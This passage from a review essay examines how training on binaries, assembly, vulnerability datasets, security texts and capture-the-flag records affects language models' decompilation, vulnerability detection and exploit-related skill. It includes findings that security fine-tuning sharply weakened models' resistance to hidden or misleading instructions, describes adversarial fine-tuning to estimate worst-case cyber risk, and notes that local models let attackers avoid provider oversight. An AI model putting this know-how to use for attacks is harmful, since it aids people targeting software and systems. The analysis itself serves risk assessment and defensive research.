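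Kohli and colleagues ran eight systems on the same 45,000 binaries. The binaries came from 500 functions, chosen to cover a range of difficulty, in ExeBench, a public collection of C functions with test inputs. One of the systems, DeGPT, prompts a general model to act in turn as a referee, an adviser and an operator who accepts or rejects changes. Another, FidelityGPT, has a general model find and then correct distortions in pseudo-C, guided by similar examples. A third, SCCDEC, compiles a model's first draft and gives the model the result as an example before it tries again.

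| System | Model | Input | Compiles with the right interface | Passes tests | Identical machine code | Readability compared with pseudo-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | general, repeated feedback | pseudo-C | 64% | 58% | 22% | +0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | general | pseudo-C | 47% | 35% | 17% | +0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | specialised | pseudo-C | 53% | 33% | 19% | +0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile | specialised | pseudo-C | 42% | 26% | 14% | +0.10 |
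| DeGPT | general | pseudo-C | 30% | 25% | 10% | +0.31 |
| SCCDEC | specialised | assembly | 18% | 7% | 6% | −0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile | specialised | assembly | 14% | 5% | 4% | −0.47 |
| Nova | specialised | assembly | 9% | 3% | 3% | −0.29 |

Agent4Decompile leads clearly on everything except readability, where it barely improves on Ghidra, and textual similarity to the original source, where it trails SK2Decompile. An analyst who wants to run or test the recovered code would choose Agent4Decompile, but one who only wants to read it might well choose FidelityGPT or SK2Decompile.

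The systems in this ranking differed in more than paired training, so the ranking does not show that paired training is useless. The general systems all ran on Gemma 4, a recent model with 31 billion parameters, while the specialised systems used their own, mostly older models. The top system also had feedback that the others lacked. The fairest comparison is probably between systems that read pseudo-C and get no test results. Their scores were nearly equal, with the two general systems passing 35 and 25 percent of tests and the two specialised ones passing 33 and 26 percent. Paired training seems to have helped an older model roughly as much as size and newer general training helped Gemma.

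The results may also be contaminated, since ExeBench is older than every model in the comparison and any of them may have been trained on the source code of the test functions. Kohli and colleagues reply that they care more about the ranking than the absolute scores, but that answers the concern only if contamination helped all the models equally. LLM4Decompile might have benefited more, because its developers trained the version that takes assembly as input on pairs from another part of ExeBench.

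The ablations separate some of these causes. Kohli and colleagues took 50 of the functions, compiled them for x86-64 at two optimisation levels and removed the names. With 100 binaries in total, each percentage point is a single binary, so small differences mean little. They first varied the form in which Gemma received the function:

| Input | Passes tests |
|---|---|
| Raw bytes, written as hexadecimal numbers | 6% |
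| P-code, Ghidra's intermediate representation | 8% |
| Assembly | 25% |
| Pseudo-C | 47% |

These differences are large given that the model's training stayed the same. Extra context, such as a diagram of the function's jumps or the contents of its constant data, had no consistent effect.

Further experiments kept pseudo-C as the input and changed other parts of the system. A smaller Gemma with 12 billion parameters passed 37 percent, compared with 47 percent for the larger model. Giving the larger model one round of compiler errors, but no information about the tests, raised its result to 59 percent. Having a model review the code without a compiler reached 51 percent and made the code more readable. Compiler feedback therefore helped about as much as using a model more than twice the size, and neither change involved paired data.

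### Optimisation, small processors and other languages

Wang, Hu and Leach (2025), in *Context-Guided Decompilation*, say optimised binaries are where existing methods most often fail to produce code that runs. In the large comparison by Kohli and colleagues, Agent4Decompile's pass rate also fell, from 64 percent with no optimisation to 54 percent at the highest level, and SK2Decompile's fell from 42 to 30 percent. They tested the same 500 functions at every level, so this decline, unlike the one Koller and Schmidt saw in naming functions, can't come from a changing set of test items.

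The penalty may be shrinking. Hu and colleagues gave a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, access to the compiler, ten tests per function and their symbolic comparison. The recovered code passed all the tests in 97.2 percent of 960 tasks, and in at least 92 percent at the highest optimisation level on both processors. Only 56.5 percent of the tasks also completed the full symbolic comparison with no difference detected, mainly because many comparisons never finished. The 960 tasks come from just 120 functions, selected because they compile cleanly in every configuration, and the system received each function's interface in advance, conditions that real binaries are unlikely to meet.

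Results on embedded processors vary by design. Agent4Decompile scored 66 percent on the MIPS design common in routers, slightly better than its 64 percent on x86-64, but only 40 and 41 percent on the two ARM designs for microcontrollers, the tiny computers inside sensors and appliances. These ARM designs use a compact instruction set called Thumb-2, and every system that reads pseudo-C did worse on them than on x86-64. SK2Decompile also dropped from 39 percent on x86-64 to 19 percent on RISC-V, an open processor design. SK2Decompile was trained on x86-64, but the drop may instead reflect worse pseudo-C for RISC-V, because DeGPT, which uses a general model, also fell from 31 to 19 percent.

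Languages other than C are much harder to decompile. Kohli and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 translate the 50 functions into five other languages, compiled the results and asked Gemma to recover the source, with one round of compiler feedback. The figures are the percentage of functions that passed their tests.

| Original language | Recovered in the same language | Recovered in C |
|---|---|---|
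| C | 59 | – |
| C++ | 12 | 27 |
| Fortran | 11 | 29 |
| Ada | 1 | 13 |
| Rust | 1 | 10 |

For four of the five languages, decompiling to C worked better than decompiling to the original language. The exception was Go, which reached 16 percent when decompiled to Go. Both Ghidra's C-like output and the large amount of C in training data could explain the advantage of C, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

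Some of these scores understate the models' ability. In C++ and Rust, 80 to 88 percent of the recovered functions compiled but had the wrong interface, so the test program couldn't call them. Some of these functions may still have had correct logic. Most Fortran functions ran but gave wrong answers, which is a more serious failure. The test functions were originally written in C, so they probably contain few of the features that distinguish typical Rust or Go programs.

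### What paired data still adds

A capable general model no longer seems to need paired data to decompile ordinary C. The decompiler Ghidra uses handwritten rules to translate machine code into text that resembles C. The model then repairs that text, and training on ordinary source code prepares it well for this. If a developer left all paired data out of such a model's training, users with a decompiler and a compiler would probably lose little.

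There is no direct test of this, however. An off-the-shelf model, which the researchers didn't train further, may already have seen pairs of machine code and source, for example from the public Decompile-Bench dataset. It might also have learned from assembly that had no source attached.

The case for paired data is stronger when the model is small or has to work directly from assembly. The 6.7-billion-parameter CIM matched GPT-5.6 on assembly, at least on short problems. Liu and colleagues also note that an organisation can run a small model on its own machines, which matters if it can't send a confidential binary to an outside company. Running a model locally would also help an attacker who didn't want a provider to see what they were doing.

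The advantage on pseudo-C is now narrow. AutoDecompiler beat DeepSeek's coding agent by only about two percentage points, and it had reinforcement learning as well as paired training. Liu and colleagues found that AutoDecompiler consistently outperformed same-sized models trained on the same data that answered only once. Much of its lead over earlier specialised models therefore comes from learning to use feedback, which general coding models also learn from training on ordinary software.

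## Training on assembly, compiler representations and raw bytes

Training on a lot of assembly might make a model better at finding flaws in binaries and recognising malware, as well as at decompilation. It might even help the model write better source code, because compiled code spells out details that source code leaves implicit. If so, leaving low-level code out of a corpus would weaken the model in ways that a good decompiler couldn't make up for. Several groups have trained models on compiled code for such purposes, but all of their tasks are neutral or defensive, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks.

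### What low-level training adds to a coding model

Meta's LLM Compiler is an early and very large example. Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Large Language Model Compiler*, started from the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Code Llama, an open model for programming. They compiled the public code that Code Llama had already trained on, then trained the model on the resulting 185 billion tokens of intermediate representation and 216 billion tokens of assembly, mostly for x86-64. They used another 145 billion tokens to train it to imitate a compiler by predicting how a list of optimisations would change a program.

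The purpose was neutral. In one set of exercises, the model chose compiler settings to make a program smaller, and in another it translated assembly into intermediate representation. Cummins and colleagues call the second task disassembly, although it goes a step further than ordinary disassembly. They checked each translation by compiling it back to assembly. On 2,015 pieces of code from a standard benchmark, the larger model's output compiled 45 percent of the time, and they report an exact match with the original for 14 percent. GPT-4 Turbo's output compiled 6 percent of the time and never matched, and Code Llama did worse. But neither had been trained on the task, and both often got the syntax wrong.

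To see what each stage of training contributed, the researchers also trained versions of the smaller model that skipped some stages. Every version did the disassembly exercises, and the researchers tested each one on 500 programs.

| Training before the disassembly exercises | Output that compiled back to assembly |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Code Llama's original training | 39.0% |
| The same, plus low-level pretraining | 44.2% |
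| The same, plus imitating the compiler | 45.2% |
| The same, plus choosing compiler settings | 49.4% |

Code Llama's original training accounts for 30 percentage points, though it included very little low-level code. Adding hundreds of billions of tokens of low-level code raised the result by only about 5 more points, or 26 programs out of 500. Some of that gain may come from the extra training in general, because the version without low-level pretraining received no other training in its place. On the other hand, the disassembly exercises contained 80 billion tokens of mostly low-level code and may have taught the model much of what it would otherwise have learned from the pretraining.

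Higgins and Alvarez (2026), in *LLM-Based Embeddings for Program Analysis and Optimization*, looked for a benefit on another neutral task, predicting whether a small program would run faster on a computer's main processor or on its graphics chip. They trained a small classifier on the internal representations that unchanged language models produced for each program. With the 7-billion-parameter LLM Compiler, the classifier was right 91.2 percent of the time for one graphics chip and 87.5 percent for another. With Code Llama, it was right 92.1 and 88.4 percent of the time. Higgins and Alvarez suspect that LLM Compiler's training taught it about the size of programs but not about their speed. Combining representations of the source code and the intermediate representation improved their results on recognising which algorithm a program implements, with an error rate of 1.54 percent. That shows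 the value of having both forms as input, not of training on both.

### From low-level code to better source code

*IRCoder* (Paul, Glavas and Gurevych, 2024) is the cleanest test of whether training on compiled code improves ordinary programming. It took six coding models with 1.1 to 7.3 billion parameters and further trained three versions of each. Every version received another 1.5 billion tokens. The first version's data contained only source code and other text. The second's included 450 million tokens of intermediate representation. The third's included 200 million tokens of intermediate representation on its own and 600 million tokens that paired programs with their compiled form. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of short programming problems the models solved at the first attempt, averaged over seven languages.

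| Added training | Average of six models | Code Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and text | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| With intermediate representation | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| With source code and intermediate representation in pairs | +1.3 | +2.2 |

Training on intermediate representation alone had almost no effect. Paul and colleagues conclude that pairing it with source code helps because the model can then connect constructs in different programming languages through their shared compiled form.

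The programs in the pairs may have helped even without their compiled versions. They came from a collection of solutions to programming contests and similar exercises that the other two mixtures didn't include, and the test also consisted of short programming problems. A fourth mixture, with the solutions but not their compiled form, would have separated the two effects.

The paired models also repaired between 0.6 and 3.3 percentage points more bugs than the original models. Bug repair is somewhat closer to security work, but Paul and colleagues give no bug-repair results for the other mixtures. They acknowledge that a better coding model might also be better at writing malicious code, but they did not test this.

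Training on compilers' intermediate representation also seems to improve translation between programming languages. In *Code Translation with Compiler Representations*, Szafraniec et al. added it to the training of a model that translates between C++, Java, Rust and Go, and got 11 percent more correct translations on average.

LLM Compiler, by contrast, got worse at Python. After the low-level pretraining, the smaller model's score on a set of Python problems fell from 32.9 to 28.0 percent, and the larger model's fell from 36.0 to 34.1. By the end of all the training, they were down to 26.8 and 25.6. The models probably forgot some of their Python because only about 15 percent of the pretraining mixture was anything other than low-level code, rather than because assembly itself is harmful. IRCoder's paired mixture kept nearly half of its tokens for ordinary code and text, and its models lost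 nothing noticeable. Low-level data therefore improves source-level skill slightly at best, and too much of it reduces that skill.

### From source code to low-level skill

Transfer in the other direction, from source code to binary code, looks stronger. Code Llama's head start in disassembly is one example. *Transforming Generic Coder LLMs to Effective Binary Code Embedding Models* found that general coding models can mostly recognise similar pieces of binary code without further training. Analysts use this kind of comparison to find copies of a known flaw in other software. However, the models' training data may have included some assembly from the web, so the skill may not come entirely from source code.

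Source code can also help indirectly, by improving the explanations a model learns from. In *C-ing Clearly*, Poncu, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) had one language model write reports on pieces of assembly, with access to the original C code in some versions, and then trained another model to produce such reports from the assembly alone. They tested whether the trained models could name the type of vulnerability in a function. The researchers, most of whom work for the security company Bitdefender, present this as defensive work.

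Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the true answers that it finds). If P is precision and R is recall, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that names every known type of flaw for every function would have perfect recall but a low F1 score. A larger model wrote the reports for Llama, while Qwen wrote its own. The last column leaves out reports that didn't mention the function's known flaw.

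| Reports used in training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Qwen2.5, filtered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 4.0 | – |
| Written from assembly only | 4.9 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Written with the C code at hand | 9.9 | 18.5 | 24.0 |
| Written in three steps, starting with the C code | 12.8 | – | – |

Access to the C code at least doubled Llama's score. It lowered Qwen's score until the researchers filtered the reports, after which it added only 2.2 points. Most of Qwen's improvement came from training on reports of any kind. The quality of the explanations clearly matters, but the evidence that they need source code is mixed.

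The scores are also too low for practical use, even on a fairly easy test. All 500 test functions came from a set of vulnerable ones, so the test can't measure how often a model would flag safe code as vulnerable. The assembly came straight from a compiler, with function names and labels that a stripped binary wouldn't have. Every trained version learned from assembly, so the experiment can't show how well a model would do after training on the same flaws only in C.

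*ASMA-Tune* (2025) trained a model to understand assembly using descriptions, conversations and reasoning exercises. Removing the conversations roughly halved the overall score, which is further evidence that explanations matter. A model may therefore learn less from a large corpus of bare assembly than from a much smaller one that explains what the assembly does.

### Raw bytes and malware

Some models are trained on raw bytes instead of assembly. General language models handle raw bytes badly, as Kohli and colleagues found when they gave such a model hexadecimal input instead of pseudo-C.

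In *Large Byte Model*, Störtz, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this for malware analysts at the security company CrowdStrike. They gave two open models 5,120 new tokens for common byte sequences, then trained the models to predict the next bytes in a file and answer questions about it. Their collection had 631,759 real programs, of which 43 percent were malware and 24 percent adware. They added about 3.2 million snippets of compiled code from 44 ordinary open-source projects, each explained in English by another language model.

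The table shows each model before and after training, next to the best of three general models without special training. The figures are percentages, except in the second row, which gives F1 scores.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| File type and processor architecture | 6 → 98 | 3 → 96 | 81 (Nemotron 3 Super) |
| Malicious or benign | 22 → 82 | 8 → 89 | 77 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
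| Malware family | 0 → 62 | 0 → 69 | 50 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Instruction that differs in meaning from the others | 30 → 41 | 30 → 28 | – |

The much-quoted results of 98 percent for architecture and 69 percent for malware family come from two different models. The last row is the most informative about transfer because it tests whether a model's internal representations group instructions by what they do. Störtz and colleagues put random guessing on this test at 25 percent. Llama, the better model at recognising malware, did no better on it than before its training. Llama also needed at least a few hundred examples of a malware family to recognise that family reliably. It seems to have learned what known malware looks like more than how machine code works. Recognising malware families helps defenders sort incoming files but does little to help attackers find new flaws.

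Adding the explained snippets, which contained no malware, to the training data raised accuracy on malware families from 60 to 69 percent for Llama and from 39 to 62 percent for Mistral. This suggests some transfer from ordinary code. The models trained on the snippets also had more data overall, so the gain isn't purely due to the snippets' content.

*Beyond Raw Bytes*, which Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, is a more controlled comparison of training on raw bytes, disassembly, decompiled code and all three together. For each type of input, they trained small models of about 60 million parameters from scratch. Some models first learned to predict missing or upcoming code in roughly 800,000 programs, mostly malware, while others trained only on the final tasks. These tasks were defensive: detecting malware, identifying its family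 and labelling its behaviour.

Pretraining improved results by an average of only 1.1 percent. The headline gain of up to 28.6 percent comes from a single configuration, in which a model given disassembly went from 50.0 to 78.6 percent accuracy at detecting malware. Half the test files were malware, so its accuracy without pretraining was no better than chance. When the same design was given raw bytes, pretraining lowered its accuracy from 80.8 to 57.1 percent. Because the results varied so much in both directions, the average is a better guide than the maximum.

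Kurlandski and colleagues also compared the executable code in a collection of 1.9 million samples that is popular in malware research, and found only 720,000 distinct programs. Removing the duplicates lowered one of an existing classifier's scores by 35.6 percentage points, because the same programs had appeared in both its training and test data. Störtz and colleagues don't describe a similar check, so some of Large Byte Model's accuracy may come from testing on near-copies of its training programs.

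Pretraining on bytes may not need to involve programs. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) pretrained a model on the bytes of TIFF image files, and the model then learned to classify malware faster than one trained from scratch, with lower training error by the second pass through the data. Images contain no machine code, so at least part of the benefit of such pretraining must come from general practice with byte sequences. A study that attributes a gain to machine code would need to compare machine code with other kinds of bytes in pretraining.

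### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have varied the share of machine code in a large pretraining run and measured the effect on offensive skill. Doing so would require training several otherwise identical models from scratch, each with a different share of machine code, and testing them on decompilation, vulnerability discovery and exploit building.

No existing study fully tests how low-level code in pretraining affects security capability. LLM Compiler has sufficient scale, but it added low-level code to a model that had already finished pretraining and never tested it on security. IRCoder matches the amount of training across the models it compares, but it uses intermediate representation instead of machine code and tests only ordinary programming. C-ing Clearly tests for vulnerabilities, but it trains all its models on the same kind of assembly. *On Code-Induced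 Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the right method. Its 3,331 experiments changed one property of the code at a time, such as variable names, comments or programming language, and measured the effect on reasoning. But its ten languages don't include assembly, its largest model has 8 billion parameters, and it also used models that had already finished pretraining.

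One obvious reason for the gap is the compute this experiment would need for several large training runs. According to Cummins and colleagues, training the Code Llama models took 1.4 million hours on A100 graphics processors. Training a model with no exposure to assembly would also be hard, because assembly appears in tutorials, bug reports and forum posts as well as in code files.

The answer could differ between the three tasks. Results so far suggest that general programming skill carries over well to reading low-level code, especially when a decompiler does the first part of the work. Low-level data is more likely to help with exploits, because they often depend on exactly where things sit in memory, which source code doesn't show. But a model with a debugger can look up many of those details while it works, so training on them might still help only a little.

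## Training on vulnerability records, security texts and hacking exercises

Ordinary code corpora contain many vulnerable functions but don't label them. Some security datasets do, while others explain attacks in prose or record every step of a hacking exercise. Researchers who trained models on these datasets got very uneven results, even though this kind of data should be the most likely to produce offensive skill directly.

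### Labelled functions

To build a large set of labelled functions, researchers usually collect changes that programmers made to fix known vulnerabilities. They label the old version of each changed function as vulnerable and the new version as safe. This takes little effort, but a fix often also changes neighbouring functions that were never vulnerable, so their old versions are mislabelled.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly flawed data had distorted results. In small hand-checked samples, only 25 percent of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, a popular dataset, were actually vulnerable, compared with 60 percent in DiverseVul, a newer one. About 13 percent of BigVul's vulnerable test functions also appeared in its training data.

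Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. They labeled a function vulnerable only if it was the only function the fix changed or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it. They also removed duplicates and tested models on newer code than the models had been trained on. The table shows the results for StarCoder2 with 7 billion parameters. Each vulnerable function was paired with its fixed version, and the last column gives the share of pairs in which the model judged both correctly.

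| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 35.23% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 0.89% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 2.30% |

The fall in F1 from 68 to 3 percent somewhat overstates the decline in detection ability, because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul and F1 drops when the target is rarer, even for an equally good detector. But rarity doesn't affect the score on pairs, which also fell sharply. Training on PrimeVul itself helped only slightly, and the model still labeled both versions safe in 88 percent of pairs.

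Later work has supported the criticism of the older labels. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets. AI agents rebuilt the old and fixed versions of the programs, ran them and tried to trigger each flaw.

| Dataset | Label confirmed | Label rejected | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| DiverseVul | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
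| PrimeVul | 92.2% | 1.4% | 6.3% |

Two of the researchers then reviewed 581 of the decisions without knowing what the agents had concluded, and agreed with at least 90 percent of them in every group. PrimeVul's labels appear to be reliable.

CodeT5, a small language model trained on BigVul, had an F1 of 88 percent on the original test labels but only 61 percent on the corrected ones. Retraining it on corrected labels raised the lower score to 70 percent. Bad labels therefore can't fully explain the collapse that Ding and colleagues saw. Removing copies and testing on newer code probably contributed too.

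It is less clear whether better labels produce better detectors. When Zhang and Chen left the relabelled functions out of the BigVul test, four of the five detectors did worse after retraining, although four of five did better on DiverseVul. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Newer datasets haven't solved the problem either. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) introduces a dataset of 503,332 functions and grades the reliability of each label, but acknowledges that this reduces label errors without removing them. Nong, Du and colleagues surveyed vulnerability data in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026). Of the 90 datasets they could check for measures against overlap between training and test data, 49 had none.

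Even with decent data, models may not learn what makes code vulnerable. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) compared language models with a simple classifier that saw only code metrics, such as a function's length and complexity. The best fine-tuned language model had an F1 of 20.69 percent and the simple classifier 20.32 percent. Both did better than random guessing, which would get about 4 percent, but the language model may have learned little more than that long, complicated functions are more often vulnerable.

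F1 can also reward a model for raising the alarm about everything. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models on pairs to separate the two. Suppose a model ignores the code and calls any function vulnerable with probability p. It judges a pair correctly if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one, which happens with probability p(1 − p). It gets the pair exactly backwards with the same probability. The difference

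net score = share of pairs correct − share of pairs reversed

is therefore zero for such a model, whatever the value of p. A model that flags every function also has a net score of zero, yet its F1 is 67 percent when half the functions are vulnerable. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 67 percent too. It had called both versions vulnerable in 82 percent of pairs, and its net score was 0.09.

Seven of the 68 models had received extra security training. Their net scores ranged from −0.03 to +0.04, about what a model would get without reading the code. Grok 4.3, a general model, scored 0.22, but it is probably much larger than they are. Qwen3-8B gives a better comparison because its size stayed the same. It scored −0.02 before its general post-training and 0.12 afterwards, a gain of 0.14, which is larger than the highest score of any security-trained model.

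These tests may understate what the models learned, because they give the model one function without the code that calls it. In an earlier audit that Zhang and Chen used as a check, human reviewers confirmed 104 functions as vulnerable but judged that none could be recognised as vulnerable from the function alone. A test that let the model open other files and run the program would be much fairer.

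Training on explanations seems to help more than training on bare labels, as it did for assembly. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, first trained a model on the original PrimeVul data and got poor results, which they blamed on wrong labels and missing context. They then filtered the data, added examples that span several functions, and included worked explanations written by two larger models. On the team's tests, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat both larger models, as well as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A version trained to give only the answers did worse, especially on kinds of flaw it hadn't seen in training.

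Most of the test functions came from the same collections as the training data, which may have favoured the small model. The commercial models are also now well out of date. Still, the experiment suggests that labelled functions can teach a model to detect vulnerabilities if the labels are right and the training data includes the reasoning behind them. Nie and colleagues tried adding general reasoning exercises in mathematics, science and coding, but saw no benefit. They suspect the model had already learned what it could from similar material in pretraining.

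The larger models o3 and Claude seemed to already know how the web server Nginx handles requests, an advantage that the security training didn't supply. On a modified version of Nginx, they found flaws that depended on distant parts of the program, even when the test hadn't shown them the relevant code. Nginx is open source, so they could have learned how it works from an ordinary code corpus.

### Security texts

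Vulnerability records, catalogues of attack techniques and guides for defenders are much easier to collect than correctly labelled code. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) mid-trained models on such texts, most of them rewritten by another model as explanations, paraphrases, and questions with answers. They then trained the models to follow instructions, using both general and security conversations.

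The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7 percent across 13 security tests, 13.1 percentage points more than Qwen3-8B. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 63.2 percent, 8.6 points more than Qwen3-32B. The smaller model slightly outscored GPT-5.4-mini (61.2 percent), but all the models were tested with their separate reasoning modes switched off.

They ran the same tests on several earlier security models. Foundation-Sec and Primus rely mainly on further pretraining on large amounts of raw security text, and RedSage combines such text with synthetic conversations. The last two columns show how many PrimeVul pairs each model judged correctly, first when answering directly and then when reasoning step by step in the answer.

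| Model, about 8 billion parameters | Average of 13 tests | PrimeVul pairs, direct | PrimeVul pairs, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no added security training | 48.6% | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| Primus-8B | 50.6% | 0.3% | 13.4% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 53.5% | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| RedSage-8B | 56.5% | 1.6% | 14.8% |
| MiST-8B | 61.7% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Foundation-Sec and Primus-8B started from Llama models, so the table can't show whose security data is best. The average is also a poor measure of how well a model finds vulnerabilities. MiST-8B has by far the highest average, but when the models reason step by step, it judges only 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than Qwen3-8B, or about nine of the 435 pairs.

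Most of MiST's gain came from other kinds of question. On one test, a model reads a description of an attack and names the techniques used, choosing from a standard catalogue. Qwen3-8B scored 9.4 percent and MiST-8B scored 57.3 percent, a difference that accounts for 3.7 points of the 13.1-point average gain. A model may be able to identify what an attacker did and still fail this test because it hasn't learned the catalogue's labels.

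An ablation suggests that the security texts account for only part of the improvement. Ovadia and colleagues trained another copy that skipped the mid-training but received the same instruction training. It averaged 57.6 percent, compared with 62.4 percent for the model with mid-training at that stage. The texts therefore added 4.8 points, while the other 9 points over Qwen3-8B came from starting with Qwen's pretrained model and applying the team's own instruction training. That training included both security and general conversations, and no version used only the general ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 9 points, if any, depended on security data.

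The form of the text mattered more than the amount. The team also trained a model on about 2.4 billion tokens of mostly raw security text, including the Primus collection, then gave it the same instruction training as MiST. MiST did better on nearly every test, although its mid-training used about half as much text. When MiST's mid-training used only one kind of rewriting, its average score fell by 2.1 to 3.7 points, and removing any one kind lowered it by 1.4 to 2.8. If a developer left out the original documents but kept versions rewritten by a model, the trained model would therefore probably still learn most of what the documents teach.

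Mid-training also helped the models gain more from later, more specific training. When the team trained both MiST and Qwen on PrimeVul's labelled pairs, MiST improved more at both model sizes. Testing security texts and labelled functions separately may therefore understate their combined value.

None of this measures the ability to attack. Most of the 13 tests are multiple-choice questions or require the model to sort a short description into a category. The question gives the model the relevant facts, and the model only has to recognise the right answer. An attacker has to find a flaw that nobody has pointed out, in code that may run to millions of lines, then produce an input that triggers it. Many attempts will fail, and the attacker has to work out why. Ovadia and colleagues describe their results as evidence of better knowledge and structured analysis, and did not test tool use or long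 tasks.

Models fine-tuned on security data can score well on knowledge tests and still become less safe. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 54,928 examples of security questions and answers, including some malicious material. The best model scored 92.5 percent on a 10,000-question knowledge test, but safety scores fell for all seven. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.95 to 0.15 on a test of resistance to hidden or misleading instructions.

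The fine-tuned models had become easier to misuse, but they hadn't necessarily learned to carry out new attacks. This complicates comparisons of offensive skill before and after security training. If the original model refuses some tasks and the trained one doesn't, the score will rise even if the model has gained no skill.

### Records of exercises

A labelled function or an article usually leaves out the work between suspecting a flaw and proving it. Data that includes this work is scarce, because producing it means getting the old software running and making the attack succeed. Nong and colleagues cite a project that produced 23 working exploits from 448 publicly known vulnerabilities. They found only three datasets devoted mainly to execution traces, which record what a program did while it ran.

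Capture-the-flag exercises are hacking puzzles that a player solves by recovering a hidden string, so a computer can check the answer. Zhuo and colleagues trained models on records of such exercises in two projects. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) used a language model to generate plausible sessions of commands and outputs from public write-ups of solved exercises, without running any commands. Training on these sessions improved results by up to 13.1 percentage points on three collections of exercises. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) set up 658 working exercises and trained models on only 486 successful sessions, which improved results by up to 11.6 percentage points.

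Both figures are the largest gains rather than the averages, but they are still notable for only 486 examples. So few examples can't have covered much of security. More likely, they taught the models how to keep working through a long exercise with the tools available, using knowledge the models already had from pretraining.

The largest gain so far comes from training on real software. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 on records of another model working with known vulnerabilities, along with security questions and examples of fixes. They tested it on CyberGym, which gives a model a program's source code and a description of a flaw. The model must produce an input that triggers the flaw, crashing the old version of the program but not the fixed one.

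| Model | Parameters | CyberGym tasks solved in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 397 billion | 29.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 | about 1 trillion | 51.7% |
| OpenAegis (Qwen 3.5 after the training) | 397 billion | 58.1% |

The training nearly doubled the base model's score. The trained model outscored two much larger general models, as well as GLM 5.2, which had produced the training records. This is the best evidence that security-specific data can substantially improve a skill close to building exploits, although taking control of a machine requires more than causing a crash.

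Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the overall result doesn't show what in the data produced the gain. Part of the gain may come from learning a general working method. GLM 5.2 had a written guide to analysing vulnerabilities when it produced the records. In a separate test, GLM solved 46.5 percent of tasks in 15 minutes with the guide, compared with 43.3 percent in an hour without it. The guide added almost no security facts, but it made GLM check its evidence far more consistently. After training, OpenAegis followed a similar procedure without the guide.

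It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the security content, because there was no comparison with a second copy of Qwen 3.5 trained on as many records of ordinary programming work. That copy might have improved too. In Singhal and colleagues' comparison, agent traces slightly improved ordinary bug fixing, so general practice with tools may help. Some of the training vulnerabilities also came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software, which is the source of CyberGym's vulnerabilities. The model may therefore have practised on some of the same projects, even if it never saw the same flaw.

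OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss suggest a smaller effect. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, to assess the risk of releasing it. For cybersecurity, they trained it with reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag exercises. The trained model still performed worse than o3, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high cyber risk.

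Expert, well-funded training on hacking exercises therefore didn't make up for the difference between gpt-oss and o3, a better general model. The comparison doesn't measure how much the training improved gpt-oss, and o3 may have had some security training too. The result is also from 2025, and the base model was weaker than the one Yang and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning depends on the model succeeding at least occasionally, so a stronger model might well learn more from the same kind of exercises.

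### Are failed attempts the missing data?

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra et al., 2026) argues that models lack data on failed attacks. Published accounts of an attack usually describe the attempt that worked and leave out those that didn't. The paper puts the ratio at 49 failures to each success, and argues that a model that learns only from successes will see vulnerabilities where there are none. It also calls for fuller records of what a tester sent and what the system replied, more examples of multi-step attacks, and more information about how serious a flaw is for a particular business.

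The reporting bias is real, and general models raise many false alarms. Dahiya and colleagues tested six general models and their own specialised model on 150 functions, 72 of which were safe. The general models called between 15 and 46 percent of the safe functions vulnerable, compared with 9.7 percent for the specialised model. But with so few safe functions, the specialised model made only four fewer such mistakes than Codex 5.3, the general model with the fewest (7 compared with 11). The team had also trained its model to call a function safe when uncertain, which reduces false alarms whether or not the training data includes failures.

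Their tests on web applications give a further reason for doubt. The five applications contained a total of 118 known vulnerabilities. The table shows how many of these Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found under different conditions.

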